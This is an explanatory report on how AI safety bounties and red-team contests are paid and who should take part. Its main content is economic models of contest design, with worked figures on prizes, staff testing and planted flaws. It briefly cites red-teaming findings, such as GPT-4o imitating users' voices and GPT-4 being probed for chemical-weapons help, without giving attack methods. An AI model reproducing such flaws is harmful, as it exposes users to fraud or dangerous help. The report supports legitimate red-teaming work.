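# AI safety bounties and red-team contests when insiders know more than outsiders: who should take part and how to pay them

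## What is an AI safety bounty, and who counts as an insider?

AI safety bounties and red-team contests pay people to find dangerous behaviour in an AI system before it causes harm or someone exploits it. AI companies, public institutes and independent organisations run these programmes. Participants can differ widely in what they know. An engineer who helped to train a model may remember which safeguards caused problems, while a member of the public sees only how the finished product responds. This difference affects who takes part, how hard they work, who gets paid and whether anyone finds a flaw, meaning any behaviour or weakness that a programme would pay to learn about.

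### How the programmes pay

A safety bounty is a standing offer to pay for each valid report of unsafe behaviour in an AI system, so someone who searches without finding a problem earns nothing. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* covers harmful actions by the company's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user), provided the report points to plausible and material harm. Before paying for a report, staff must triage it by checking that it is valid, new and serious.

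A red-team contest is a time-limited competition in which participants attack an AI system for prizes. In security work, a "red team" is the group that plays the attacker. Gray Swan ran the *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* for about four weeks in spring 2025, with the UK's AI Security Institute among the sponsors. It divided $171,800 in prizes under several rules. The largest part, $86,000, went by rank to the participants with the highest number of successful attacks, or "breaks". The first person to break a given model on every target in a wave of the contest earned a $300 bonus. Another $45,000 came in three pools that participants shared in proportion to their breaks. If participants made 3,000 breaks in a period with a $15,000 pool, each break earned $5, but if they made 6,000, each earned $2.50. Each participant's breaks were therefore worth less when rivals made more of them.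 A bounty that pays a fixed price per report doesn't have this effect, unless a rival reports the same flaw first.

In contracted red-teaming, the developer chooses the testers, gives them access, often before release, and pays them for their time regardless of what they find. OpenAI hired about 50 academics and other experts to test GPT-4 in this way. Each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the work, and most of those whom Murgia (2023) interviewed for the Financial Times article *OpenAI's red team* received roughly $100 an hour, or between $1,000 and $4,000 each. OpenAI's *Red Teaming Network* (2023), a standing pool of experts, also paid for time and added non-disclosure agreements. An hourly rate moves the risk of finding nothing from the tester to the developer, but it also weakens the incentive to find something.

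### From software bugs to model behaviour

AI safety bounties are modelled on software bug bounties. A company lists the systems that outsiders may test, a security researcher reports a weakness with the steps to reproduce it, and the company confirms the report and pays. Some people make a good living from this. The 22 most successful hackers on HackerOne, a platform that runs bug bounties, had each earned more than $1 million in total, according to HackerOne figures that Patrick Levermore cites in a 2023 report for the think tank Rethink Priorities.

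In 2020 Miles Brundage and many co-authors proposed extending the practice to AI. They argued that people with no tie to a developer had too little incentive to look for bias and safety problems and no formal channel for reporting them. They recommended pilot programmes with payments that rise with severity. They acknowledged that the analogy with software is imperfect, because a developer may have no ready fix for a flaw in an AI model. But they thought payment could still make sense, because users benefit from accurate documentation of a system's flaws.

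Levermore's report turned the proposal into workable designs. Rethink Priorities defines a safety bounty as a program that rewards members of the public, or hunters who have proved themselves in earlier contests, for each issue they find in a model's behaviour. Participants receive no salary, and ordinary bug bounties cover the company's servers. This definition includes some red-team contests in the sense used above.

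In the design that Levermore ranked highest, an independent organisation or a government defines a dangerous capability and pays up to $1 million to anyone who shows that a publicly available model has it. In another, a developer invites reports under broad criteria and a panel of experts decides which deserve a prize of up to $10,000. In his remaining design, trusted hunters test a private system by invitation only, with extra information about its training or extra tools, for up to $100,000. The prizes differ because a sponsor can afford a very large prize for a precise and demanding feat, but could owe any amount if it offered a large prize under loose criteria.

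### Degrees of inside knowledge

An insider has non-public knowledge of a system through work for its developer. An outsider knows only what the public or an ordinary user can learn. A third group, partial insiders, includes contracted testers and Levermore's invited hunters. They are not employees, but the developer gives them some of an insider's access or information.

Employees have access to artefacts, such as the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behaviour), the training data and the results of internal tests. They have resources, including computing power and the tools to retrain a model. They also have information about methods and plans, and some influence over what the company does. But they face constraints, such as confidentiality agreements, shareholdings and friendships with colleagues, that make them less free to speak than outsiders. The table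 compares five typical cases on these dimensions, though contracts vary.

| Person | Artefacts | Resources | Information | Influence | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety engineer at the developer | Weights, data and test results within the team's remit | Company computing power and internal tools | Current methods and some plans | Can change the system or press for changes | Employment contract, confidentiality, often shares |
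| Former employee | None | Own means | Memory of past methods and problems | Old contacts | Confidentiality terms that may outlast the job, perhaps shares |
| Contracted evaluator | Sometimes a pre-release version | Access for the length of the project | A briefing on known limits and safeguards | Findings go to the staff who decide | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Invited bounty hunter | Perhaps a view of the model's internal activity | Temporary extra tools | Perhaps some details of training | Through reports | Vetting, usually confidentiality |
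| Ordinary user | None | The public product | Published material | Public complaint | Terms of service |

Former employees are the hardest to classify. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Defining Insider Threats* counts as an insider anyone who "has or had" authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. That definition, meant for organisations worried about sabotage and theft, still covers people who have resigned, but resigning makes a good deal of difference to someone hunting for flaws, because they lose access at once and their knowledge goes out of date.

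How quickly it does so is a matter of guesswork. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a 2026 post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck guessed that an employee's private information is worth about as much as knowing what well-connected outsiders will learn over the next 2.5 months. Buck talks to company staff all the time, so an ordinary user must be further behind. The guess also covers information useful for making AI go well in general, not just for finding flaws. Buck thought employees were furthest ahead on how companies train current models to behave safely, what problems come up in that training and how companies prevent misuse, which is exactly what a flaw-hunter would want to know. If the estimate is roughly right, a former employee's general knowledge loses much of its edge within a few months, but the memory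 of a particular unrepaired weakness stays valuable for as long as the weakness lasts.

Current employees do not know everything either, because companies keep some projects separate from one another. Buck thinks being a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outsider and the chief executive, but a sizeable gap remains. For example, a safety engineer may know little about a product that another team built.

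### Four things a searcher may know

Access matters to a search because of the knowledge it brings. Four kinds of private knowledge affect whether searching is worthwhile, and the same person rarely has all four.

One thing insiders may know more about is what a flaw is worth. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) describes how testers of GPT-4o, a model that can speak, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. An outsider could take this for a harmless glitch or for something useful to fraudsters. Staff who know how the company grades harm can make a better guess at what it would pay. Even they can't be sure, because after testing, OpenAI's teams still have to work out whether an existing policy covers each example and, if none does, whether to write one.

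Knowing where flaws are likely to be is a separate advantage. An engineer might know that a safeguard had little testing in a certain language without knowing what a report about it would earn. Ahmad and colleagues report that internal teams at OpenAI generally make the first choice of areas to test, because they are the first to see evaluation results and know the details of the model's development. A sponsor can reduce this advantage. For example, Gray Swan kept the models in its contest anonymous and warned that participants who tried to identify them risked disqualification.

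Outsiders can often search for flaws with less effort than insiders. Andrew White, a professor of chemical engineering whom Murgia interviewed, probed GPT-4 for help with chemical weapons and could judge the model's suggestions himself. A software engineer at the developer would have needed a chemist. Each participant also knows better than anyone else, including the sponsor, how much effort their own search takes, so outsiders have private knowledge too.

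The last kind of inside knowledge is knowing which flaws the developer has already found. Under the capability bounty that Rethink Priorities favours, a hunter wins only by going beyond what the developer's existing testing partners have shown. An outsider can therefore spend a week rediscovering something that has been in the company's records for months, while an employee with access to those records can check them before starting.

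### Prize, effort and equilibrium

All four kinds of knowledge affect a participant's expected payoff, which is the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it, minus effort. Effort is the time and money the participant spends searching, which is lost whether or not they win. According to Rethink Priorities, OpenAI's 2022 ChatGPT Feedback Contest drew 1,500 entries for 20 prizes of $500 in credit for the company's services. The average entry had a 1 in 75 chance of winning and an expected prize of about $6.67. Someone who valued an hour at $20 and cared only about the prize should have spent no more than 20 minutes on an entry.

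The chance of winning usually depends on what other people do. Economists often model this with a lottery contest, in which each participant's chance of winning equals their share of total effort. Suppose that Ana and Ben compete for $8,000. If Ana spends *x* dollars' worth of effort and Ben spends *y*, Ana's expected payoff is

8,000 × *x* / (*x* + *y*) − *x*.

Ana should keep adding effort as long as another dollar of it raises her expected prize by more than a dollar. One more dollar raises it by 8,000*y* / (*x* + *y*)², so she should stop when this equals 1. The two are in the same position, so *x* = *y*, and each puts in $2,000 of effort. Each then wins half the time and can expect a net gain of $4,000 − $2,000 = $2,000.

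Neither Ana nor Ben can do better alone. If Ben spends $2,000, Ana's payoff falls to $1,800 when she spends $3,000 and to about $1,667 when she spends $1,000. A set of choices is an equilibrium if no participant can gain by changing only their own. It may not be the outcome the participants would like best. If both spent $1,000, each could expect $3,000, but Ana could then raise her payoff to about $3,333 by spending $2,000, and Ben would have the same incentive.

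How much a participant should spend also depends on what she expects her rival to spend. If Ana believes that Ben will spend $6,000, the best amount for her to spend drops from $2,000 to about $930, and if she expects him to spend $8,000, she should not take part. Crowding out is this fall in one participant's willingness to search when others are expected to search. An insider with a reputation for finding everything first could have that effect on outsiders even if he spent nothing.

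In the model, a lottery contest always has a winner, but a real search can end with the prize unclaimed and the flaw still in place. The model is closer to Gray Swan's shared pools, at least if breaks grow in proportion to effort, because each participant's share of the money there equals their share of the breaks.

### What the sponsor wants

Sponsors run these programmes for different purposes, and a rule that serves one purpose can fail another. Suppose a system has two parts, a flaw is equally likely to be in either one, and a day's work on a part shows whether the flaw is there. If two outsiders each choose a part at random and work on it for a day, they find the flaw three times in four, missing it only when both choose the wrong part. An insider who knows which part is weak finds it every time in one day. A sponsor whose goal is to find the flaw should prefer the insider, even though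 the total effort is halved.

Maximising total effort is a sensible goal when the sponsor wants to measure how well a system resists attack. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Attackers succeeded at least once against every model, so the useful comparison was how many attacks succeeded against each. Such counts are informative only when there are a great many attempts.

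Other sponsors want findings that the public can believe. Ahmad and colleagues give this as one reason to bring in independent experts, whose involvement reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest. Independence matters most when a search turns up nothing, because a sceptic learns little from a developer's own employee who reports no problems after a week of testing. The same report from outsiders is more convincing if they stood to earn a large prize and had enough access to look properly. Confidentiality makes findings harder for the public to trust. Members of OpenAI's network test under non-disclosure agreements, and although the company has published many red-team findings, it decides which ones the public sees.

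## Does admitting more people make it likelier that a flaw is found?

A sponsor whose main aim is to find a flaw has a reason to admit more people, since a bounty pays nothing until someone succeeds, but each extra participant may also crowd out others. Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan (2023) modelled this trade-off in *Crowdsearch* for any search with a prize at the end, including bug bounties. They found that a larger crowd can do worse than a smaller one, and that even an unlimited crowd may miss the flaw.

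### How people decide whether to search

In their model, a sponsor invites *n* people to look for a single flaw, and each decides whether to search. Searching costs a person *c* dollars' worth of effort. People know their own cost but not anyone else's. Everyone also knows the distribution of costs, *F*(*c*), which is the probability that a person's cost is *c* or less. Each searcher independently finds the flaw with probability *q*, which is lower for flaws that are harder to find. The sponsor pays one prize, *V*, and draws the winner at random if several people find the flaw.

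In equilibrium, people search only if their cost is no higher than a cut-off, *c*\*. A randomly chosen invitee therefore searches with probability *F*(*c*\*) and finds the flaw with probability *qF*(*c*\*). The chance that at least one of the *n* people finds it is 1 − (1 − *qF*(*c*\*))ⁿ, and the expected number of searchers is *nF*(*c*\*). Since all searchers are equally likely to end up with the prize, dividing the chance of success by the expected number of searchers gives each searcher's chance of winning. Someone whose cost is exactly at the cut-off must expect to break even, so

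*c*\* = *V* × [1 − (1 − *qF*(*c*\*))ⁿ] / (*nF*(*c*\*)).

Suppose the prize is $10,000, a searcher finds the flaw half the time, and each person's cost of searching is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to $10,000. If only Ana is invited, she expects to win $5,000 on average by searching, so she searches if her cost is below that. She searches half the time and succeeds in half of those searches, which gives the sponsor a 25% chance of finding the flaw. If Ben is also invited, each expects to win less because the other may find the flaw too, and the cut-off falls to about $4,444. Each now searches only 44% of the time, but the chance that at least one of them finds the flaw rises to about 40%, because Ben's searching more than makes up for the drop in Ana's.

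### When a larger group does worse

Crowding out can also be the stronger effect. In one example from Gersbach and colleagues, anyone who searches is certain to find the flaw (*q* = 1), but most people's costs are close to the value of the prize. If the paper's prize of 1 represents $10,000, half of the population has a cost above about $9,660 and only 12% have one below $9,000. The table gives the results for groups of two to six. The two middle columns follow from the paper's figures.

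| People invited | Cut-off | Chance that a given person searches | Expected number of searchers | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9,151 | 17.0% | 0.339 | 0.3106 |
| 3 | $8,951 | 10.9% | 0.327 | 0.2924 |
| 4 | $8,828 | 8.3% | 0.330 | 0.2917 |
| 5 | $8,739 | 6.7% | 0.337 | 0.2948 |
| 6 | $8,669 | 5.7% | 0.345 | 0.2989 |

Going from two invitees to four lowers the cut-off by only $323, but so many people have costs in that range that each invitee becomes slightly less than half as likely to search. The average number of searchers therefore falls slightly. Searchers also overlap more often, and a second search is wasted when the first is certain to succeed. The chance of success starts to rise again with the fifth invitee, but by the same formula it doesn't exceed the original pair's until there are nine.

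A very generous prize can have a similar effect. In the paper's other example, search costs are spread evenly between zero and $10,000, and the prize is $19,990. With two people, both almost always search, and they find the flaw 99.99% of the time. With four people, the cut-off falls to $7,042 and the chance of finding the flaw falls to 99.23%.

The losses in both examples are small, less than two percentage points in the first and less than one in the second. If these cases were typical, a sponsor would risk little by inviting more people. But they show that an extra invitation doesn't always help, especially if only a few people can search at a reasonable cost.

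The problem disappears when the flaw is hard enough to find. An extra searcher who will probably miss the flaw barely reduces anyone else's chance of the prize, so few people drop out because of him. He is also unlikely to duplicate a successful search. Gersbach and colleagues prove (Proposition 7) that, for any ordinary spread of costs, there is a level of difficulty beyond which a larger group always does better, whatever the size of the prize.

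How hard the flaw must be to find before more people always help depends on people's costs. If costs range evenly upwards from zero, the proof implies that more people always help when *q*, the chance that a single searcher would find the flaw, is below about 72%. For the costs behind the table, *q* has to be below about 9%. A dangerous behaviour that a developer's own testers have repeatedly missed could well be that hard to find. A sponsor hardly needs a crowd to find easier flaws, such as a weakness in a safeguard that most competent attackers can break in an afternoon.

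### What an unlimited crowd can achieve

Even if more people always help with a hard flaw, whether inviting everyone makes success certain depends on the lowest cost in the population. Gersbach and colleagues consider a $10,000 prize and a flaw that each searcher has an even chance of finding (*q* = 1/2). When costs are spread evenly from zero to $10,000, ten invitees find the flaw 78% of the time and 100 find it 99% of the time. When everyone's cost is $2,500 higher, so that costs run from $2,500 to $12,500 (1/4 to 5/4 in the paper's units, where the prize is 1), ten invitees find it only 48% of the time, 100 find it 74% of the time and 2,000 find it 79.4% of the time. The chance never exceeds 79.7%, however many people the sponsor invites.

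The reason is that the number of people who search stops growing. In a very large crowd, only people with costs close to the minimum take part, and they enter until another searcher would expect to lose money. If *c* now stands for the lowest cost and *κ* for the expected number of searchers, entry stops when

*c* = *V*(1 − e^(−*qκ*)) / *κ*,

where e is the constant 2.718…, the base of natural logarithms. The expression 1 − e^(−*qκ*) is the chance that somebody finds the flaw. With a lowest cost of $2,500, *κ* is about 3.19, whether the sponsor has invited ten thousand people or ten million. About 4% of the time nobody searches at all, and about 16% of the time people search and miss.

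The sponsor could do more by making searches cheaper. Halving the lowest cost to $1,250, perhaps by supplying better tools or documentation, would raise the chance of success from 80% to 98%. Doubling the prize would have the same effect on entry, but the sponsor would pay twice as much for each success. Gersbach and colleagues also point out that some people search partly out of interest or for their reputation. If enough of them would take part for almost nothing, the lowest cost is effectively zero, and a large crowd can be almost sure to find a flaw.

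### How large the prize should be

Let *W* be what finding the flaw is worth to the sponsor. In a very large crowd, searchers only just cover their costs, so each additional searcher costs the sponsor *c* on average. That searcher is useful only if she finds a flaw that everyone else has missed. The sponsor should therefore raise the prize until *W* × *q* × (the chance that everyone else misses) equals *c*. Gersbach and colleagues show that the prize that achieves this is

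*V* = *Wc*(ln *Wq* − ln *c*) / (*Wq* − *c*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that finding the flaw is worth $100,000 and the other figures are as before, so that *W* = 10, *q* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.25. The formula gives 2.5 × ln 20 / 4.75, or about 1.58, which is a prize of roughly $15,800. About six people search on average, and they miss the flaw 5% of the time. The sponsor could reduce that figure, but the extra searchers would cost more than the extra flaws were worth. Compared with a $10,000 prize, the sponsor's expected gain after paying the winner rises from about $71,700 to $80,000.

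The best prize grows much more slowly than the value of finding the flaw. If finding it were worth $10 million, the formula would give a prize of only about $38,000, because people who can search at a cost of $2,500 don't need a large prize to take part. The difficulty of finding the flaw affects the best prize more. If each searcher had only a 10% chance of finding the original $100,000 flaw, the best prize would be about $46,200, and the crowd would still miss the flaw a quarter of the time. These results apply to very large crowds. In small groups, the best prize can rise or fall as the sponsor invites more people.

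Gersbach and colleagues also ask whether the sponsor should divide the money among several people who find the same flaw. For a fixed total, a single prize attracts the most searchers and equal prizes attract the fewest. A sponsor may still prefer to split the money if the total is too generous. In their example, two people look for a flaw worth $20,000, and splitting a $10,000 budget into prizes of $7,500 and $2,500 raises the sponsor's expected gain from $8,889 to $9,600, because the second prize often goes unpaid. A single prize of $6,667 would raise the expected gain further, to $10,000, so a sponsor who is free to choose the amount does not need a second prize.

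### When staff search first

Developers also have staff who test the system, and their work can crowd out outsiders.

Gersbach and colleagues consider an expert who searches whatever the cost, perhaps because the sponsor pays for her time, and who has the same claim to the prize as anyone else who finds the flaw. An expert who always finds the flaw guarantees success, but adding a weaker one can make success less likely. Adding an expert with an 11% chance of finding the flaw to the two people in the first row of the table lowers the overall chance from 0.3106 to 0.2924, the same drop that a third ordinary participant would cause. The expert finds some flaws that the other two would have missed, but her presence discourages them from searching, and that loss outweighs the gain. Gersbach and colleagues conclude that a sponsor who hires an internal team must make sure that it is good enough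 relative to the crowd.

Staff often search before a bounty opens, and the developer fixes the flaws they find. In a footnote, Gersbach and colleagues give the entry condition for a similar arrangement, in which the sponsor keeps the prize if the expert succeeds, but they do not work out what happens in a large crowd. The remaining figures on staff are new calculations for this report, using the same model.

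Suppose that staff find and remove the flaw with probability *a*. Outsiders know *a* but can't tell whether the flaw is still there. They can win only if staff missed it, so they enter until

*c* = *V*(1 − *a*)(1 − e^(−*qκ*)) / *κ*.

If staff find the flaw 30% of the time in the earlier example (a prize of $10,000, a lowest cost of $2,500 and *q* = 1/2), the expected number of outside searchers drops from 3.19 to 1.43. When staff miss the flaw, outsiders find it only 51% of the time. The chance that staff or outsiders find it is therefore 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.51, or about 0.66, compared with 0.797 when staff do nothing.

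Extra searching makes success less likely because fewer outsiders then take part. The 30% chance that there is nothing left to find affects an outsider as much as a 30% cut in the prize. To cover a cost of $2,500, she used to need a 25% chance of winning. Now she needs a 36% chance of winning when the flaw is still there, which is possible only if fewer people compete with her.

The sponsor can reverse the effect by raising the prize to *V*/(1 − *a*), which is about $14,300 here. Outsiders then have the same expected reward as before and return in the same numbers. The overall chance of success rises to about 0.86. The expected payout is about $7,970, the same as without a staff search, because the sponsor pays a larger prize less often. Staff wages are extra. The table gives the results for other values of *a*.

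| Chance that staff remove the flaw | Expected outside searchers at $10,000 | Overall chance of success at $10,000 | Prize that restores entry | Overall chance at that prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.19 | 80% | $10,000 | 80% |
| 10% | 2.64 | 76% | $11,100 | 82% |
| 30% | 1.43 | 66% | $14,300 | 86% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | $20,000 | 90% |
| 80% | 0 | 80% | $50,000 | 96% |

At a fixed prize, the worst case in the table is a staff team that succeeds half the time. Even an outsider with no rivals could then expect only $2,500, so no outsider has a reason to search. Staff working alone would have to find the flaw about 80% of the time to give the sponsor the same chance of success as the crowd alone. In the large-crowd model, whatever the prize, lowest cost and level of difficulty, better staff make overall success less likely as long as the prize stays the same and some outsiders still take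 part.

Internal testing can still be worthwhile. A sponsor that leaves the prize at $10,000 when staff succeed 30% of the time saves more than half of its expected payout, and might reasonably prefer the saving. In small groups, staff can easily raise the overall chance of finding a flaw. If Ana is the only outsider and her cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to $10,000, a staff team that succeeds 30% of the time raises that chance from 25% to 42%. But the calculation suggests that a developer who improves its internal testing should offer outsiders more for the flaws that remain. Those flaws are also likely to be harder than average to find, which lowers *q* and strengthens the case for a higher prize.

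Outsiders' beliefs about the staff matter as much as what the staff have done. If outsiders overestimate the staff, they'll stay away from a system that still has plenty of flaws. They'll also stay away if they expect the staff to have already recorded any flaw they might find, but not fixed it.

### Planting a flaw

Another way to bring outsiders back is to guarantee that there is something to find. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) suggests that a sponsor insert a flaw and offer a prize for finding it, alongside the prize for real ones. The sponsor gains nothing from the discovery of the planted flaw itself, but people who look for it may find a real one. An earlier version of the crowd model, *Decentralized Attack Search and the Design of Bug Bounty Schemes* (2023), already let the sponsor plant a bug.

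In this version of the model there may be no real flaw, which discourages searchers just as prior testing by staff does. A dollar spent on a planted flaw attracts more people than a dollar added to the prize for a real one, because the planted flaw certainly exists and the sponsor can make it easy to find. The sponsor never needs more than one planted flaw, because it does best to put all the money for planted flaws on the one that is easiest to find.

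The paper's example has two potential searchers, whose costs are spread evenly between zero and $10,000 if one unit is again $10,000. A real flaw exists with probability one half, a searcher finds an existing flaw half the time, and finding it is worth $20,000. With a prize budget of $5,000 and no planted flaw, the sponsor's expected gain is about $880. Moving part of the budget to a planted flaw raises the gain to about $1,110 and the chance of finding a real flaw, if there is one, from about 12% to 21%. Planting helps in this example only if the budget is below about $9,400, since a larger budget can attract enough people through the real prize alone. More generally, planting helps when the budget is tight, when real flaws are likely or when finding them is very valuable.

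Adding a prize for an easy planted flaw would also help with the staff team that succeeds 30% of the time. By the same formulas, the sponsor could keep the $10,000 prize for the real flaw and offer about $2,500 for the planted one. Entry would recover fully, and the overall chance of success would again be 0.86. The expected payout would be the same as with a single $14,300 prize, but the sponsor would pay at most $12,500.

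Participants have to believe that the planted flaw exists, but a sponsor could save money by lying about it. Gersbach and colleagues describe several ways to prevent this. The sponsor could publish a cryptographic commitment to the altered code, which works like a sealed envelope, and open it when the search ends. It could also use a zero-knowledge proof to show at the start that the flaw exists without revealing where it is. A notary's statement might also be enough. Gersbach and colleagues add that a planted flaw can help a sponsor estimate how many people are really searching, revive interest in an old programme and decide whose reports to read first.

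The proposal is for software, where inserting a bug is easy. In an AI system, the sponsor would have to plant a behaviour and be sure that it did no harm if users came across it. Staff who know about the planted flaw could claim the prize or tip off a friend, which is a good reason to keep insiders out of this part of a programme, even if they are welcome in the rest.

### Restricting entry

A sponsor can also choose who takes part. *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction*, a 2025 preprint by Liu, Li and colleagues, makes a strong case for a shortlist. In their model, the organiser can see how able each registered contestant is, admits only the most able and gives the prizes to those who put in the most effort. To get the greatest effort from any one person, the organiser should admit just two people and give the whole budget to the winner, however ability varies among the contestants.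 Shortlisted contestants face stronger rivals than they would in an open contest, but so few that each has a better chance of winning and works harder.

If the organiser wants the greatest total effort, the shortlist should be longer and should grow in proportion to the number of people who register. Liu and colleagues prove that when a very large number of people register, the best shortlist never includes more than 31.62% of them, provided that each extra unit of effort is as hard for a contestant as the last. With 1,000 people registered, the limit is about 316. The organiser should then split the budget equally among everyone on the shortlist except the person who comes last.

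This result matters to a sponsor who wants to measure a system's resistance to attack, but it is much less useful for finding a particular flaw. Someone always wins in this contest, as in the lottery contest, whereas two searchers who each have an even chance of finding a flaw will both miss it a quarter of the time. The organiser also has to judge ability in advance. A developer can look at a security researcher's record on earlier programmes, but that record may not predict how well the researcher will do against a new kind of AI system.

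Gersbach and colleagues reach a less definite answer for searches. In an extension of their model, people differ in how likely they are to find the flaw, and everyone knows who is better. An insider known to be good at finding flaws will therefore search at costs that would deter an outsider. By slightly changing the examples in which a larger group does worse, they show that admitting only the most capable people can raise or lower the chance of success, and so can admitting only the least capable. This proves that no entry rule is right in every case, but it isn't evidence that a sponsor should turn away its best searchers.

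### Effort, multiple flaws and misuse

The crowd model leaves out how hard people work. Each person either searches or doesn't, and in the basic version everyone who searches has the same chance of success. Gersbach and colleagues defend this by arguing that a search often has a large fixed cost and that people tend to give it their full effort once they have started. That is plausible when participants have to learn how a complicated AI agent works before attacking it, but less so for a chatbot, which they can test for ten minutes or ten weeks. With a chatbot, as in the lottery contest, rivals can lead a participant to work less without driving anyone out.

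The basic model also includes only one flaw to find. The paper outlines an extension to many flaws, in which people add up what they can expect to earn from all of them. Ten equally difficult flaws worth $1,000 each would attract the same large crowd as one worth $10,000, and in the example with a lowest cost of $2,500, the crowd would find about eight of the ten on average. But this assumes that one search covers every flaw. A person testing whether an AI model will imitate a user's voice is not also testing whether it will help make a chemical weapon. Real participants have to choose where to look, and a crowd can leave part of a system untested because everyone expects the rewards to be elsewhere.

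The most serious omission for safety work is that a person who finds a flaw may exploit it. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* (Zhou and Hui, 2026) includes this possibility in a model of software bounties. A company searches for a weakness in its own system and offers a reward to the first outsider who reports it. Outsiders choose how hard to search, and differ in how much they could gain by exploiting what they find. A bounty can be worthwhile even if outsiders are poor at finding weaknesses, because it gives some would-be attackers a reason to report the problem instead. The bounty improves security overall, but it can lead the remaining attackers to try harder.

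Zhou and Hui also find that a bounty can become less attractive to the company as more people take part, and that the company should sometimes lower the reward as the number of willing reporters grows. Unlike a sponsor who sets a prize to maximise the value of what the crowd finds, the company also has to pay for its own search and worry about attackers. They note that the reward and internal effort that are right for the company can still be wrong for society. An AI developer may face the same problem if much of the harm from a flaw would fall on people other than its customers.

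## Who works harder and who earns more when only insiders know what a flaw is worth?

The crowd model assumes that everyone knows the size of the prize. In practice, an employee may know whether the company would treat a problem as severe, while an outsider can only guess. Suppose both notice that an AI model behaves oddly in long conversations. Either could spend days turning this into a convincing report, but only the employee knows whether the company would pay a lot or a little for it. In the simplest model, the employee works no harder than the outsider on average and wins less often, but still earns more.

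### A contest in which one side knows the prize

Suppose Ana and Ben compete in another lottery contest, but Ana now works for the developer and knows the prize, *v*. Ben is an outsider who knows only which prizes are possible and how likely each one is. Economists call this a common-value contest because the prize is worth the same to both of them.

Let *x* be Ana's effort and *y* be Ben's. As before, Ana stops adding effort when *vy* / (*x* + *y*)² = 1, which gives

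*x* = √(*vy*) − *y*.

If the prize is smaller than Ben's effort, Ana spends nothing.

Ben has to choose one amount to cover every possible prize. He stops when another dollar would raise his expected prize by a dollar on average, so that

E[*vx* / (*x* + *y*)²] = 1,

where E means the average over all possible prizes. Ana's choice makes (*x* + *y*)² equal to *vy*, so the expression in square brackets simplifies to *x*/*y*. Its average is 1 only if Ana's average effort equals Ben's. Setting the average of √(*vy*) − *y* equal to *y* then gives

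*y* = (E√*v*)² / 4,

as long as Ana takes part whatever the prize.

*Tullock Contests with Asymmetric Information* (Einy, Haimanko and colleagues, 2014) derives this equilibrium for any finite list of possible prizes and proves that it is the only one. A Tullock contest is a lottery contest. The paper builds on *Information in conflicts* (Wärneryd, 2003), which studied the same kind of contest when the prize can take any value in a range.

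### A prize of $4,000 or $16,000

Suppose the prize is equally likely to be $4,000 or $16,000. The square roots of the two prizes average about 94.87, so Ben spends 94.87² / 4, or $2,250. Ana spends √(4,000 × 2,250) − 2,250 = $750 when she knows the prize is small and $3,750 when she knows it is large. Her average is also $2,250.

Ben contributes $2,250 of the $3,000 of effort spent on a small prize, so he wins it 75% of the time. He wins a large prize only 37.5% of the time. Overall he wins 56% of contests, because Ana largely leaves the small prizes to him. Einy and colleagues prove that the less-informed person always wins more often in a two-person contest of this kind, provided the possible prizes all differ.

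Ben wins more often but earns less than Ana, because the prize averages $8,000 when he wins and about $12,600 when she does. His expected payoff is $4,500 in prize money minus $2,250 of effort, or $2,250. Ana's is $5,500 minus $2,250, or $3,250. If neither knew the prize, each would spend $2,500 on effort and expect to gain $2,500. The averages would be the same if both knew it, with each spending $1,000 on effort for a small prize and $4,000 for a large one.

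Ana's knowledge therefore earns her an extra $750 and costs Ben $250. The remaining $500 comes from the sponsor's side, since total effort falls from $5,000 to $4,500. Wärneryd showed that people spend less in a lottery contest when one of them knows the prize than when both or neither do. The size of the effect depends on how far apart the possible prizes are. As long as Ana always takes part, her lead over Ben is

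E(*v*) − (E√*v*)²,

which is $10,000 − $9,000 = $1,000 here, and total effort falls by half of that amount.

If the large prize is more than nine times the small one and both are equally likely, Ana doesn't compete for the small one. With prizes of $1,000 and $19,000, Ben spends about $2,110, wins every small prize and a third of the large ones, and expects to gain about $1,560. Ana expects to gain about $4,220, even though she wins only a third of all contests.

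Outsiders can gain some of this knowledge by winning. Rentschler's *Asymmetric Information in Common-Value Auctions and Contests* (2010) models two contests in a row, where the winner of the first learns what its prize was worth and can use that to estimate the second. Suppose Ana and Ben both start out ignorant and the second prize is the same size as the first. Winning the first contest then brings an extra $1,000 in the second, so they compete as if the first prize averaged $11,000 and spend $5,500 between them. The extra $500 exactly offsets the fall in effort in the second contest. Rentschler finds that, under fairly mild conditions, total effort over both contests is at least as high as it would be if the winner learned nothing useful. A new bounty programme may similarly attract extra work from people who want to find out how the sponsor grades reports.

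### More than two participants

Some of these results hold only for two contestants. If a second outsider, Cara, joins the contest for $4,000 or $16,000, she and Ben spend $2,000 each. Together they spend the full value of the small prize, so Ana doesn't compete for it. She spends $4,000 on the large prize and wins it half the time. Each outsider now gains $1,000 on average, and Ana gains $2,000.

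In this example the average efforts are still equal, at $2,000 each, but they can differ. Einy and colleagues give a case with one outsider and two insiders. If the prize is equally likely to be $10,000 or $20,000, the outsider spends about $3,090 and each insider about $3,360 on average.

Outsiders don't always win more often, either. In another of their examples, one insider faces seven outsiders for the same two prizes. The insider stays out when the prize is small, but still wins 13.1% of all contests, while each outsider wins 12.4%. Rentschler states that a single insider is always less likely to win than each outsider, however many outsiders there are. This is true if the insider competes for every prize, but this example shows it can be false when she skips the small ones.

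The ranking of payoffs is more robust. In a lottery contest for a prize worth the same to everyone, a better-informed participant never expects to earn less than a worse-informed one, no matter how many people take part. Einy and colleagues prove this assuming that each unit of effort is as hard as the last. If each unit is harder than the last, an outsider can benefit from being unable to adjust their effort to the prize's value.

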